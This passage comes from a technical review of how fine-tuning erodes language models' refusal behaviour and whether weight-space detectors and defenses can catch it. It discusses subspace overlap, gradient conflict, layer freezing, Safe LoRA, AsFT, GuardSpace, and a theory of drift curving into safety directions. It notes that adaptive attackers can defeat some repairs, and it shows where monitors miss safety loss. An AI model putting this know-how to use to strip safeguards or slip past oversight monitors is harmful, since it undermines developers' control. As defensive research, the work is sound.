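where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the two sets of directions and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers. When the numbers are equal, this is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. For a floor and a ramp that rises at 30 degrees, the squared cosines are 1 and 0.75, so the overlap is 0.875. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For two planes in a room that is already 0.67.

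All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, useful and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most. The overlap between harmful fine-tuning and alignment was not the largest in any layer of any model, although both change how safe the model is. In the safety-tuned models, the useful update overlapped most with safety tuning, and far more than the harmful update did. This is surprising because the safe and harmful answers both came from BeaverTails, while the math problems used for the useful update did not. The pattern also held for a Llama-3.2 1B model that the researchers aligned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

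Part of the overlap may come from how the models were trained. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared the top ten output directions of drifts from different training methods. The median smallest principal angle was 6.7 degrees between ordinary fine-tuning and a close variant of it, and 54.6 degrees between ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, where the largest angle was about 90 degrees. Ponkshe and colleagues' useful and harmful runs shared a method, an optimizer and a starting model, while the developers of the aligned models had used other methods. So useful and harmful drift might overlap most with each other even if a safety subspace existed. This objection applies less to the safety-tuned models, because they also got their safety from ordinary fine-tuning.

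*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that models with emergent misalignment have similar weight updates even when their narrow training tasks differ. This similarity is evidence for a shared direction specific to harm only if benign updates from the same training method are less similar.

The fourth experiment applied the overlap measure to activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded them at the last generated token for 5,000 math problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with the math problems. But two groups can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart. For example, if harmless prompts all land near +1 on a line and harmful ones near −1, their subspaces are identical, and a threshold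 at zero separates them. The researchers accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model, but they argue against a stable subspace that holds only safety.

### False alarms from ordinary learning

The first experiment is the strongest evidence against a detector based on the energy fraction. If math training and harmful training put the same share of their drift into the reference directions, no threshold can separate them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of them harmful, and sets the threshold low enough to catch nine of the ten. The detector would also flag about 891 of the 990 harmless jobs. Measuring the amount of movement in the subspace instead of its share would probably be worse, because the math run was longer (625 steps, compared with 125 for the harmful run).

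Fine-tuning runs on closely matched data can share much of their weight updates and still differ in safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 benign answers, once with their original instructions and once with instructions rewritten in a way that eroded safety. After 25 steps, the two runs' updates to one type of attention matrix had a cosine of 0.62 (the inner product after scaling both updates to length 1).

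Some of these apparent false alarms might be correct, because math training can erode safety and Ponkshe and colleagues report math accuracy but not harmfulness for the useful runs. Zhang, He and colleagues found that training on GSM8K raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 7.6% and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 23.6% to 29.4%. Training on 100 harmful examples raised both rates much further, to above 95%. A detector should therefore rank the two kinds of run very differently, which the energy fraction did not do.

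How far this result extends depends on the reference directions, and neither set was a good estimate of the directions that matter for safety. Alignment raised Qwen-2.5 1.5B's math accuracy from 21% to 47%, so it's not surprising that the leading directions of that change also help with further math. Safety tuning avoids this problem but made the models only slightly safer. It lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74. The subspaces were also wide. The smallest held 1% of the directions, or about 40 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, whereas Perin and colleagues could restore refusal with three to six patterns.

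The experiments also used only one useful task and measured only the total drift of finished runs. They did not test the gradient of a refusal as a reference, or readings taken during training. Equal energy fractions also do not rule out detection by a learned combination of many features, and some classifiers of this kind do tell training objectives apart. The title's claim that safety subspaces are not distinct is therefore broader than the evidence, which covers only two ways of building them.

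### Signed projections

Energy is a squared quantity, so it doesn't show which way the weights moved along a direction. Suppose movement in the direction (1, 0) strengthens refusal. The drifts (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 2) both have an energy fraction of 5.9%, but to a first approximation the first makes the model refuse more and the second makes it refuse less. Their signed projections on (1, 0) are 0.5 and −0.5, which distinguishes them.

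Mode subspace overlap has the same limitation. Ponkshe and colleagues compared fine-tuning with the alignment update multiplied by −1, to represent a loss of alignment. But changing the sign of a matrix doesn't change the span of its singular vectors, so they would have got the same overlap with the original alignment update. An update that undid alignment would therefore have the same overlap as one that reinforced it.

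In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) computed the cosine between the gradient of a user's task and the gradient on a trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers. A negative cosine means that a step on the user's data makes the safe answers less probable.

| Share of harmful examples in the user's data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

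The cosine falls steadily as the data get worse, as a detector requires. The choice of reference matters as well as the sign, because the first and last values still differ after squaring removes the sign, with energy fractions of 0.04% and 2.6%.

The opposition is weak, however. A cosine of −0.16 corresponds to an angle of 99 degrees, close to a right angle, whereas Zhang, He and colleagues describe the main directions of the safety gradient as nearly opposite to harmful gradients. Both descriptions could be true if only a few leading directions are opposed and the rest of the gradient dilutes the opposition.

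### Separable gradients and entangled drift

The low-rank safety gradients of Zhang, Hu and colleagues are compatible with the conclusion of Ponkshe and colleagues, despite appearing to contradict it, because a narrow subspace can lie partly inside the broader one that task gradients span. Safety and task gradients must share some directions, because they often conflict, and vectors at right angles cannot conflict, since their inner product is zero. Both studies therefore support the conclusion that ordinary learning moves the weights along directions that matter for safety.

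Ponkshe and colleagues found that blocking that movement reduced math performance in proportion to the gain in safety, while Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that their defense keeps task performance and nearly all of the original safety. The two methods are very different, though. Ponkshe and colleagues removed all movement in a subspace, helpful or harmful, after training had ended. When the subspace contains a quarter of the directions, this discards about a quarter of the drift's energy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' defense acts only on conflicts with safety, so the model can still learn the task in other ways. At a cosine of −0.16, removing the conflicting part would discard 2.6% of the gradient's energy.

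SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues' defense, works on the same principle and gives an idea of how much task accuracy this approach loses. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, to classify the sentiment of sentences, with 5% to 25% harmful examples in the data. Llama Guard flagged an average of 49.4% of the model's answers to harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with SafeGrad. Task accuracy was 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 93.7% with SafeGrad. SafeGrad also trains on 100 safety examples throughout, so removing conflict is not the only cause of the improvement. But mixing safety examples into the data without removing conflict still left an average of 22.8% of answers flagged.

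Unlike a defense, which can remove a small conflict at every step, a detector has to decide whether the run is dangerous. Ordinary fine-tuning on data with 5% harmful examples left Gemma with a harmful score of 34.9%. Linear interpolation between the first two cosines in the table gives about +0.006 for this mixture, so a detector that flagged only negative averages would miss the run. Checking each batch separately would help only a little, because the same interpolation gives a cosine of about −0.008 for a batch of ten with one harmful example.

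## Whether safety can be lost without moving along these directions

Even if a detector's reference directions are specific to safety, training might remove refusal by moving the weights in other directions. Defenses that restrict weight updates can be used to test this. If a defense blocks movement in certain directions and the model learns its task but keeps refusing harmful requests, the loss of refusal normally depends on those directions. If the model stops refusing anyway, training can remove refusal without moving the weights in those directions.

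A test of whether safety can be lost without moving along these directions has to block or undo that movement, because refusal can also return for other reasons. For example, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples had weakened a Llama model's safety. When Guo and colleagues made the model begin its answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% without any change to the weights.

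Blocking movement along these directions also makes an update smaller, and a small enough update does little damage whatever its direction. A fair test therefore needs a control that either shrinks the update by the same amount without changing its direction or blocks movement in a random subspace of the same dimension.

### Four ways to restrict an update

Safe LoRA projects a finished update D onto the alignment directions. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that replaces D with CD, where the matrix C keeps the output directions in which the aligned and base weights differ most and shrinks the others.

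*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weight difference during training. It adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the drift outside the alignment direction, so the weights can move without penalty only along that direction.

Safety-preserving fine-tuning, a defense by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, instead works on each gradient, removing any part of the task gradient that conflicts with the refusal gradient. Suppose the task gradient is (3, −1) and the refusal gradient is (−1, 0). They conflict because their inner product, −3, is negative, so the method trains on (0, −1). If the refusal gradient were (1, 0), there would be no conflict and the task gradient would stay the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that training still converges on the task and that the loss of safety is bounded.

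*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* presents GuardSpace, a method that restricts which inputs a weight update can respond to. GuardSpace runs harmful prompts through the original model, records the inputs that reach each weight matrix, and looks for directions in which those inputs have no component. A projection P makes the LoRA change BA respond only to those directions. For every recorded input x, BAPx = 0, so the matrix gives the same output as before fine-tuning.

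Safe LoRA and AsFT allow movement along the alignment directions and restrict it everywhere else. A detector that raises an alarm when the drift enters the alignment subspace is based on the opposite assumption, that movement along these directions is harmful. If the two defenses work because of the directions they choose, that detector measures the wrong part of the drift.

### Results with and without the restriction

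AsFT and GuardSpace have the most detailed results. Both report results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. The tasks were classifying sentence sentiment (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AGNEWS) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Each cell gives the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe, followed by task accuracy, both in percent.

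| Task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.4 / 28.9 | 48.0 / 94.5 | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 | 1.2 / 95.6 |
| AGNEWS | 2.4 / 64.7 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 2.4 / 85.6 |
| GSM8K | 2.4 / 13.8 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 3.6 / 28.0 |

The figures for LoRA, Safe LoRA and AsFT are the same in both papers to the last decimal, so the GuardSpace paper probably reused them. They shouldn't count as two independent measurements. They are also noisy. With plain LoRA on GSM8K, the harmful score was 56.0% when 10% of the data was harmful but only 34.0% when 15% was.

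GuardSpace's higher accuracy may come from its larger adapters, which had rank 128, compared with rank 8 for plain LoRA. A fairer comparison is with GuardSpace's own adapters without the projection. On GSM8K, adding the projection lowered the harmful score from 52.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy changed only from 28.6% to 28.0%. The other half of the method, initializing the adapters from the parts of the weights that matter least for safety, contributed little.

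Most of these experiments used data with harmful examples. When all the GSM8K examples were benign, plain LoRA did much less damage, giving a harmful score of 8.8% compared with 2.8% for GuardSpace. On benign AGNEWS data, plain LoRA left the score unchanged at 2.4%.

### How much protection comes from smaller updates

Yang and colleagues base their case for AsFT on the finding that the drift from harmful training has a cosine of about 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that harm lies outside the alignment direction, but both cosines correspond to angles within half a degree of 90°. If the alignment direction is one long vector, about 99.99996% of the harmful drift's squared length lies outside it, so penalizing that part in effect penalizes the whole drift.

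The paper's ablation doesn't rule this out. Yang and colleagues penalized movement along the alignment direction instead and found that the harmful score stayed high. That penalty would have restricted almost none of the drift, so it's a poor control for the size of the update. The published formula is also ambiguous. If the weight difference is a full-rank square matrix, the formula projects onto the whole space and the penalty is zero, so the researchers can't have used it in that form.

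Kim, Won and colleagues later compared AsFT with other defenses on six models. It lowered the attack success rate on five of them, but those five lost between 38% and 64% of their math accuracy. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate fell from 20.8% to 5.3% and accuracy from 41.2% to 19.7%. On the sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose and the attack success rate did not fall. This pattern would be expected if AsFT protected models by making them learn less. However, Kim, Won and colleagues were testing a competing method and chose the settings for both, and the AsFT paper's own results show almost no loss of accuracy.

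Lee and colleagues ran the missing control for Safe LoRA. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples until it refused nothing, then projected each update as described above. In the control, they instead scaled each original update down to the length of its projection. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model refused after each treatment, over three training seeds. Before the harmful training, it refused 92% to 96%.

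| Treatment of the update | Share of length left | Seven matrix types, five passes | Attention matrices, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA-style projection | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Shrinking to the same length | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Projection onto a random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% |

Shrinking the update alone brought back a large part of the refusals, but the projection did better, so the direction matters too. The random subspace isn't a fair comparison because it left a much longer update. Against two attacks designed to get around a different repair, shrinking worked just as well as projecting.

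The projection keeps only the part of the drift along the main alignment directions. At equal length, that part did less harm than the full drift, which weakens the case for a detector that treats movement in the alignment subspace as the warning sign. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the top alignment directions accounted for more harm than random ones. Those experiments used different models and did not compare the projected drift with the full drift scaled down to the same length, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but neither justifies confidence in the alignment subspace as a reference.

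GuardSpace kept its math accuracy, so it can't have worked merely by stopping the model from learning. Its success on the recorded prompts follows from algebra, because the model's response to a prompt can't change if no matrix changes its output on that prompt. The algebra doesn't cover harmful prompts outside the recorded set, but in experiments the protection extended to them too. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 recorded prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than about 220.

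However, more prompts also mean more blocked directions, and the ablation compares the projection with no projection, not with a random projection that blocks as many directions. If 520 prompts have ten tokens each, they produce 5,200 input vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, which may leave no direction completely unused. The method would then have to count weakly used directions as unused. A detector based on the same idea would measure how strongly the drift responds to inputs from harmful prompts, and its chance level would be high if those inputs fill most of the space.

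### Benign examples with little gradient conflict

If fine-tuning eroded safety only through examples whose gradients conflict with it, a company could prevent the erosion by removing those examples. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ranked the Alpaca examples by the cosine between each example's gradient and the gradient of known harmful examples, then trained on the 100 with the least conflict. They repeated the experiment with a second published ranking method. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, after full fine-tuning.

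| Starting model | 100 random examples | Least conflict, gradient cosine | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| The same, plus 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing examples with little gradient conflict lowered the rate in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 percentage points. In the sixth, the selected examples did more damage than random ones. The rate never fell below 52% with the selected examples, so gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

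The experiment didn't measure the direction of the drift, and the ranking uses gradients from the start of training, so the weights may still have moved along the safety directions. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its refusal loss is x + 5y². At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so a training example that changes only y shows no conflict. But moving y from 0 to 1 raises the refusal loss by 5. A detector with (1, 0) as its only reference direction would give this drift an energy fraction of zero.

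The ranking's reference gradient also comes from compliance with one set of harmful requests, so examples that look harmless by that measure could still conflict with the gradients of refusals to other requests. The result is strong evidence against screening data once by its initial gradients, but weaker evidence against monitoring accumulated drift.

### Freezing neurons and layers

Another way to try to prevent the loss of safety is to freeze the part of the model that seems responsible for refusal. In Kim, Won and colleagues' comparison, a method that freezes individual neurons important for safety left all six models less safe than plain fine-tuning did. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 54.4% with the method and 9.3% without it. The method used its own learning rate, which may explain part of the gap, but protecting those neurons didn't preserve refusal.

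Their own method first rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates based on the inputs it receives during refusals, then freezes the entries that most affect the refusal loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing 1% of the entries gave an attack success rate of 6.8%, compared with 20.8% for plain fine-tuning, while accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 38.8%. Freezing so few entries should barely shrink the update. Yet freezing 10% gave almost the same attack success rate, 6.9%. Some of the benefit may come from the new coordinates, which change how the optimizer scales its steps. Training in those coordinates with nothing frozen would show how much.

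Lee and colleagues tested whole layers by running an original model and a copy damaged by harmful training on the same prompts, then replacing the copy's internal state after one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, this restored most refusals when done at layer 15 or any later layer (counting from zero), but not at layer 12. The harmful training had also changed the layers after the replacement, but those changes alone didn't remove refusal when the layers received the original's state.

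They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the top of the model. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama refused, over three seeds.

| Training data | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Top 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| 100 examples, 5% harmful | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
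| 100 examples, 15% harmful | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |

Freezing layers protected the model when a customer's data accidentally included a few harmful examples. The protection depended on which layers were frozen, and the model still learned its benign task. With few harmful examples, freezing also kept refusal near its original level on one other model and partly preserved it on two more. With 100 harmful examples, freezing failed on all six models, which came from four families.

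When the lower layers were frozen, the damage appeared in higher layers. In Llama, restoring refusal now required an intact state at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. In the other five models, the recovery point was also above the frozen layers. Training had removed refusal by changing the higher layers, although the changes to those layers in the unrestricted run had not been enough to remove it.

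Some safety behavior remained after this second route. Across the six models, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe despite containing no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. Counting only refusals therefore overstates the remaining harm, although most of Llama's answers were still unsafe.

Guo and colleagues locate the damage from benign fine-tuning in the final layer. When they replaced the damaged model's state there with the aligned model's, the damaged model regained 96.9% of its preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But the state after the final layer almost fully determines the next word, so this replacement would restore the preference whichever layers had been damaged. The result isn't good evidence that a detector could monitor the final layer alone.

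### Removing the main directions of the drift

Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no reference directions. They decomposed the total change in each weight matrix into singular components and removed the two largest. They tested this on four models after short LoRA runs that changed only the attention matrices. Wherever training had removed refusal, the repair restored it to between 76% and 100%, while removing two random components never raised it above 26%. The repaired models did not refuse more harmless prompts than the originals.

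In these short runs, the loss of refusal therefore depended on a few directions of the drift. But in the Llama runs on purely harmful data, the two strongest patterns held about 69% of the energy, far more than two random ones would on average, so the control doesn't show whether their direction or their size mattered. Removing the patterns also removed some of the task learning. When Lee and colleagues removed just enough patterns to restore refusal in runs on mixed data, the models kept an average of 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in how closely their own answers matched the reference answers.

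The repair weakened under ordinary changes to training. With seven types of matrix instead of four, and more passes over the same 100 harmful examples, Llama recovered less and less:

| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the drift | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Energy in the two strongest patterns | 50% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Approximate length left after removing them | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
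| Refusal after removing them | 85% | 79% | 71% | 41% | 34% |

The fourth row can be calculated from the two above it if the averages represent a typical matrix. The drift became slightly more concentrated during training, but removing its main directions helped less because the part outside them had tripled in length. The energy fraction does not reflect this growth, though by then that part was enough to suppress most refusals.

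Lee and colleagues also show that an attacker who knows about the layer freezing or the top-two repair can defeat it.

### Missed alarms

In the freezing experiment, a detector that read only layers 0 to 17 of Llama would have recorded no movement while the refusal rate fell from above 90% to almost zero. A company can avoid this failure by monitoring every matrix that training can change. But it still can't assume that the layers or directions that mattered in its calibration runs will matter in a customer's run, especially if the customer trains different matrices or trains for longer.

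There is one reference that a loss of refusal can't bypass. Take a fixed set of refusals and measure the model's loss on them. For small steps, the total change in that loss during a run is

change in refusal loss ≈ Σ gₜ · Δθₜ,

where Δθₜ is the update at step t and gₜ is the refusal gradient at the weights the model has reached by then. If the refusals have become less probable, the sum is positive, so some updates must have moved along the current refusal gradient. A run can escape detection only if the detector uses an old gradient, keeps just a few of its leading patterns, or leaves out some of the matrices. Practical detectors do at least one of these to save time and memory.

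Recomputing the full gradient of the refusal loss at every check would catch safety loss that fixed directions miss, but this requires computing the refusal loss, which measures the change directly. Monitoring directions is therefore worthwhile only if directions measured once stay accurate for much of the run, or if movement along them can be detected before the refusal loss rises.

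## How the drift toward safety-related directions develops during training

Monitoring the direction of weight updates gives useful warning only if the weights move along safety-related directions before the model stops refusing. A random update to 7 billion weights would have, on average, only about three billionths of its energy (squared norm) along 20 such directions.

Springer and colleagues calculate that a small random update of length η would degrade safety, on average, by η²/2 times the average eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, and 20 eigenvalues equal 100 while the rest are zero. An update of length 0.1 that lies entirely in those 20 directions would degrade safety by 0.5, about 350 million times as much as a random update of the same length would on average.

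Because benign fine-tuning does damage safety behavior, Springer and colleagues reject two assumptions behind this view: that updates have no structure, and that the Fisher matrix stays constant as the weights change. Their theory, from February 2026, describes how training can start at right angles to the safety subspace and still curve into it.

### A path that bends toward the safety subspace

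The theory assumes that the model is already optimal, meaning it gives every safe answer exactly the probability its developers want. At an optimum, the slope of safety with respect to the weights is zero, so a small drift Δθ reduces safety by ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix, plus an error that grows with the cube of the drift's length. Doubling a small drift in the same direction therefore reduces safety by about four times as much.

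The next step describes the path of the weights under gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t is then the sum of the learning rates used so far. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights θ\*, and H is the matrix that says how this gradient changes as the weights move, then

θ(t) − θ\* = −t g + (t²/2) H g + an error of order t³.

The first term moves the weights in a straight line opposite the initial gradient, and the second curves that path. Suppose a model has one weight s that affects safety and one weight u that affects only the task, and the fine-tuning loss is 2su − u. At (s, u) = (0, 0), the gradient is (0, −1), so training initially raises u and does not change s. By the time u reaches 0.1, the gradient is about (0.2, −1), so training is also lowering s. The formula gives u ≈ t and s ≈ −t².

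If the safety loss is 50s², it rises sixteenfold, from 0.005 at time 0.1 to 0.08 at time 0.2. Over the same interval, the share of the drift's energy in the safety direction rises from 1% to about 4%.

The Alignment Instability Condition describes when a large model would behave this way. With P for the projection onto the top d eigenvectors of F, it has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the d-th eigenvalue is at least λ, and all later eigenvalues add up to no more than a small number ε.
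- Initial orthogonality: ||P g|| ≤ ε, so the first updates almost miss the subspace.
- Curvature coupling: ||F^½ P H g|| ≥ γ, so the bend in the path points into the subspace with at least a certain strength.

In the two-weight example, λ is 100, ε is zero and γ is 20. Springer and colleagues prove that under this condition

||F^½ P(θ(t) − θ\*)|| ≥ (γ/2)t² − √λ₁ ε t − an error of order t³,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The projection therefore grows with at least the square of time once the middle term is small by comparison. Because the safety loss is half the square of the left side, its leading term is γ²t⁴/8. This is the quartic law, and in the example it gives 50t⁴, as it should.

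If the initial gradient already has a sizable component in the subspace, the projection grows in proportion to t and the loss grows in proportion to t². Harmful data may belong to this simpler case, since Yi and colleagues found that the gradients from such data oppose the safety gradient from the start.

### Problems with the quartic law

The proof has a gap at small t, where the law is supposed to apply. The formula for the safety loss has an error that grows with the cube of the total drift, and the drift is proportional to t, so the error can be of order t³. The bound therefore has the form γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³, which is negative, and so uninformative, until t exceeds 8C/γ². By then the short-time expansion may no longer be valid.

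The fourth power may still be right in the ideal case where the initial gradient is exactly orthogonal to every direction that affects safety. The loss then has no t² term. It can't have a t³ term either, because following the same path backward from t = 0 would make the loss negative, which is impossible if the starting model is optimal. But even a slight initial overlap with those directions adds a t² term, which dominates at first.

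The safety subspace can also rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues write that this adds only constant-factor and lower-order corrections, but the correction in their appendix is −ρt², where ρ depends on how fast the subspace rotates. This term grows as fast as the drift, so the law holds only if the coupling term is larger than the rotation term.

The assumption of an optimal starting model is hard to relax. The appendix offers a weaker version, in which every small drift must reduce safety by at least the quadratic amount, up to a cubic error. But this still requires the slope of safety to be zero at the starting model, because otherwise a small step in some direction would improve safety. Real models have room to improve. In *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a defense that repeatedly adjusts the weights to make answers safer lowered the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct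 from 24.0% before fine-tuning to between 2.5% and 9.5% after it.

Springer and colleagues test parts of the theory but not the growth rates it predicts. They show that the Fisher eigenvalues fall steeply, and they compare an overlap score for the final drift with the final model's harmfulness. They don't report how close the initial gradient was to orthogonal, how large γ was, or how the projection and the loss grew from step to step. Measurements at ten or twenty early steps of a run could distinguish quadratic from linear growth in t.

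The paper describes the curvature calculation as too computationally demanding to be practical, but γ requires only the product Hg, not the whole matrix H. This product can be approximated by computing the gradient before and after a small step and dividing the change by the step size. In the two-weight example, a step of 0.1 changes the gradient from (0, −1) to (0.2, −1), a rate of 2 in the safety direction. For a real model, the same compression that made the Fisher matrix manageable would work on the two gradients.

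### How early an alarm could come

Suppose a company has decided how much loss of safety it can accept and knows how large the projection is when the model reaches that limit. The table shows what an alarm set at a smaller projection would achieve if the projection grew linearly with time or with the square of time.

| Alarm set at this share of the critical projection | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
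| Share of the critical time elapsed, projection grows with t | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of the critical time elapsed, projection grows with t² | 32% | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| Share of the loss that has already occurred | 1% | 6% | 25% | 56% |

Under the quartic law, an alarm set at a quarter of the critical projection goes off at half the critical time, when about 6% of the loss has occurred. The loss at the alarm depends only on the projection, so it is the same for both kinds of growth. But accelerating drift leaves less time to react because it stays small for longer and then rises faster.

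Half the critical time may be only a few steps. The ten-example attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat lasted five steps. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 benign examples for 25 steps, with five passes and batches of 20. Training commonly starts with a gradual rise in the learning rate, which makes this worse. If the rate rises in proportion to the step number, the accumulated learning rate grows with the square of the step number, and half the critical time comes after 71% of the steps.

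The calculation also requires the size of the projection, because the energy fraction doesn't show how far the weights have moved.

### Whether first-order methods can detect the bend

Springer and colleagues claim that first-order methods and existing defenses can't detect this process. The claim is true of a check on the initial gradient. In the two-weight example, that gradient has no component in the safety direction, so measuring it more precisely would not reveal what happens next.

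A detector that reads the weights or gradients throughout training doesn't have this problem. Once the drift has entered the subspace, projecting it onto the subspace shows how far it has gone, without second derivatives. The current gradient shows the bend more clearly. At time 0.1 in the example, about 4% of the gradient's energy lies in the safety direction, compared with 1% of the accumulated drift's energy. Springer and colleagues suggest monitoring the projection's size during training as an early warning.

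The argument against projection defenses also needs a qualification, because a defense that removes the component inside a fixed subspace from every update keeps the drift out of that subspace, whatever the curvature of the loss. The defense can still fail if the directions that matter for safety rotate away from those it blocks, or if the subspace omitted some of them from the start.

Qi, Wang and colleagues measured how accurate first-order predictions are when the gradient is recent. They had Llama Guard rate a model's answers to 50 harmful prompts and computed the gradient of the rating with respect to the model's weights. They then moved the weights of two models a short distance along combinations of this gradient's leading patterns and tested the models on other harmful prompts. At the step size their defense uses, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in safety was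 0.92 with Llama Guard as judge and 0.84 with GPT-4o. The predicted change had the right sign in 94% and 91% of cases, respectively. When the steps were twice as large, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.68.

These tests moved the weights only along directions identified from the gradient as important for safety. Ordinary training moves them mostly in other directions, where the first-order effect is weaker and curvature could matter more. The results show that a first-order approximation can be accurate over short distances, but it may be less accurate for a customer's updates.

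### The order of events in a measured run

Wang and colleagues tracked the drift and the safety of Qwen3-8B as they fine-tuned it for ten passes over 5,000 examples from Dolly, or about 6,250 steps. They used LoRA with a low learning rate to get a smooth trajectory. Their Safety Score is the average rating that a separate model gives the answers, and a higher score means safer answers.

The projection on the danger vectors first rose from 0 to about 6.0 while the Safety Score fell from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score kept falling to below 1.0. An alarm set at a projection of 6.0 would have gone off before at least three quarters of the total drop in the score.

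A detector needs this order, and the quadratic formula partly explains it, because equal movements lower the score more the farther the weights have already moved. The measured drop in score grew even faster than the formula predicts. In runs on Alpaca, Qwen3-8B ended with a projection of about 8 and a score of 3.8 after training on 3,000 examples, and with a projection of about 12 and a score of −0.3 after training on 50,000. The starting score was about 5, so the drop was 4.4 times as large in the second run, while the projection was 1.5 times as large. The formula predicts a drop 2.25 times as large.

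The larger Alpaca run had 17 times as many steps as the smaller one but only 1.5 times the projection, whereas the theory's growth with the square of time (t²) would have multiplied it by nearly 280. However, the theory covers only early training, and checkpoints 150 steps apart could miss a short phase in which the drift accelerated. Wang and colleagues also used AdamW, which rescales the gradient and so follows a different path from the one in the theory. Their data therefore neither confirm nor refute the t² rate, but they show that a company can't extrapolate it over a long run.

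In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, the projection on the danger vectors rose as safety fell. The late collapse appeared in both runs of Qwen3-8B and both runs of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost safety more evenly on Alpaca. A threshold calibrated on a model whose safety collapses late could trigger a warning too late for one whose safety declines from the start.

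Wang and colleagues also calculated how much the Safety Score changed per unit of change in the projection between checkpoints, to choose reference points for their risk scores of single training examples. The five most sensitive checkpoints of each run all came in its second half, which is consistent with a late collapse. But the change in the projection becomes small when the drift slows, and dividing by it can make ordinary variation in the Safety Score look like high sensitivity.

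The danger vectors need a better control. Updates from the same training method may overlap regardless of the training data. Wang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning for both the danger vectors and the benign runs, but DPO for the safety vector. Comparison with a copy of the model fine-tuned on harmless answers of similar length would show how much of the rising projection is specific to danger. Moving the original weights along the danger vectors made the models less safe, but that doesn't explain why benign drift overlaps with those vectors.

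### Curvature that changes during training

One possible reason for the steep loss is that λ grows during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, before and after fine-tuning Llama on 100 benign examples. In one matrix of the final layer it became 11.2 times as large, while the corresponding value for a science question task became only 1.2 times as large. If the eigenvalue is eleven times as large, the same movement away from the new weights would change refusals eleven times as much.

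Part of this increase follows from estimating the matrix with the gradients of fixed refusals. In the simplest case, the gradient of a refusal's log-probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the refusal. When p falls from 99% to 90%, the gradient grows tenfold and the Fisher estimate, which squares the gradient, grows a hundredfold. The higher curvature may therefore be a result of weaker refusal as well as a cause. The same effect would help explain why safety training had earlier lowered these eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers.

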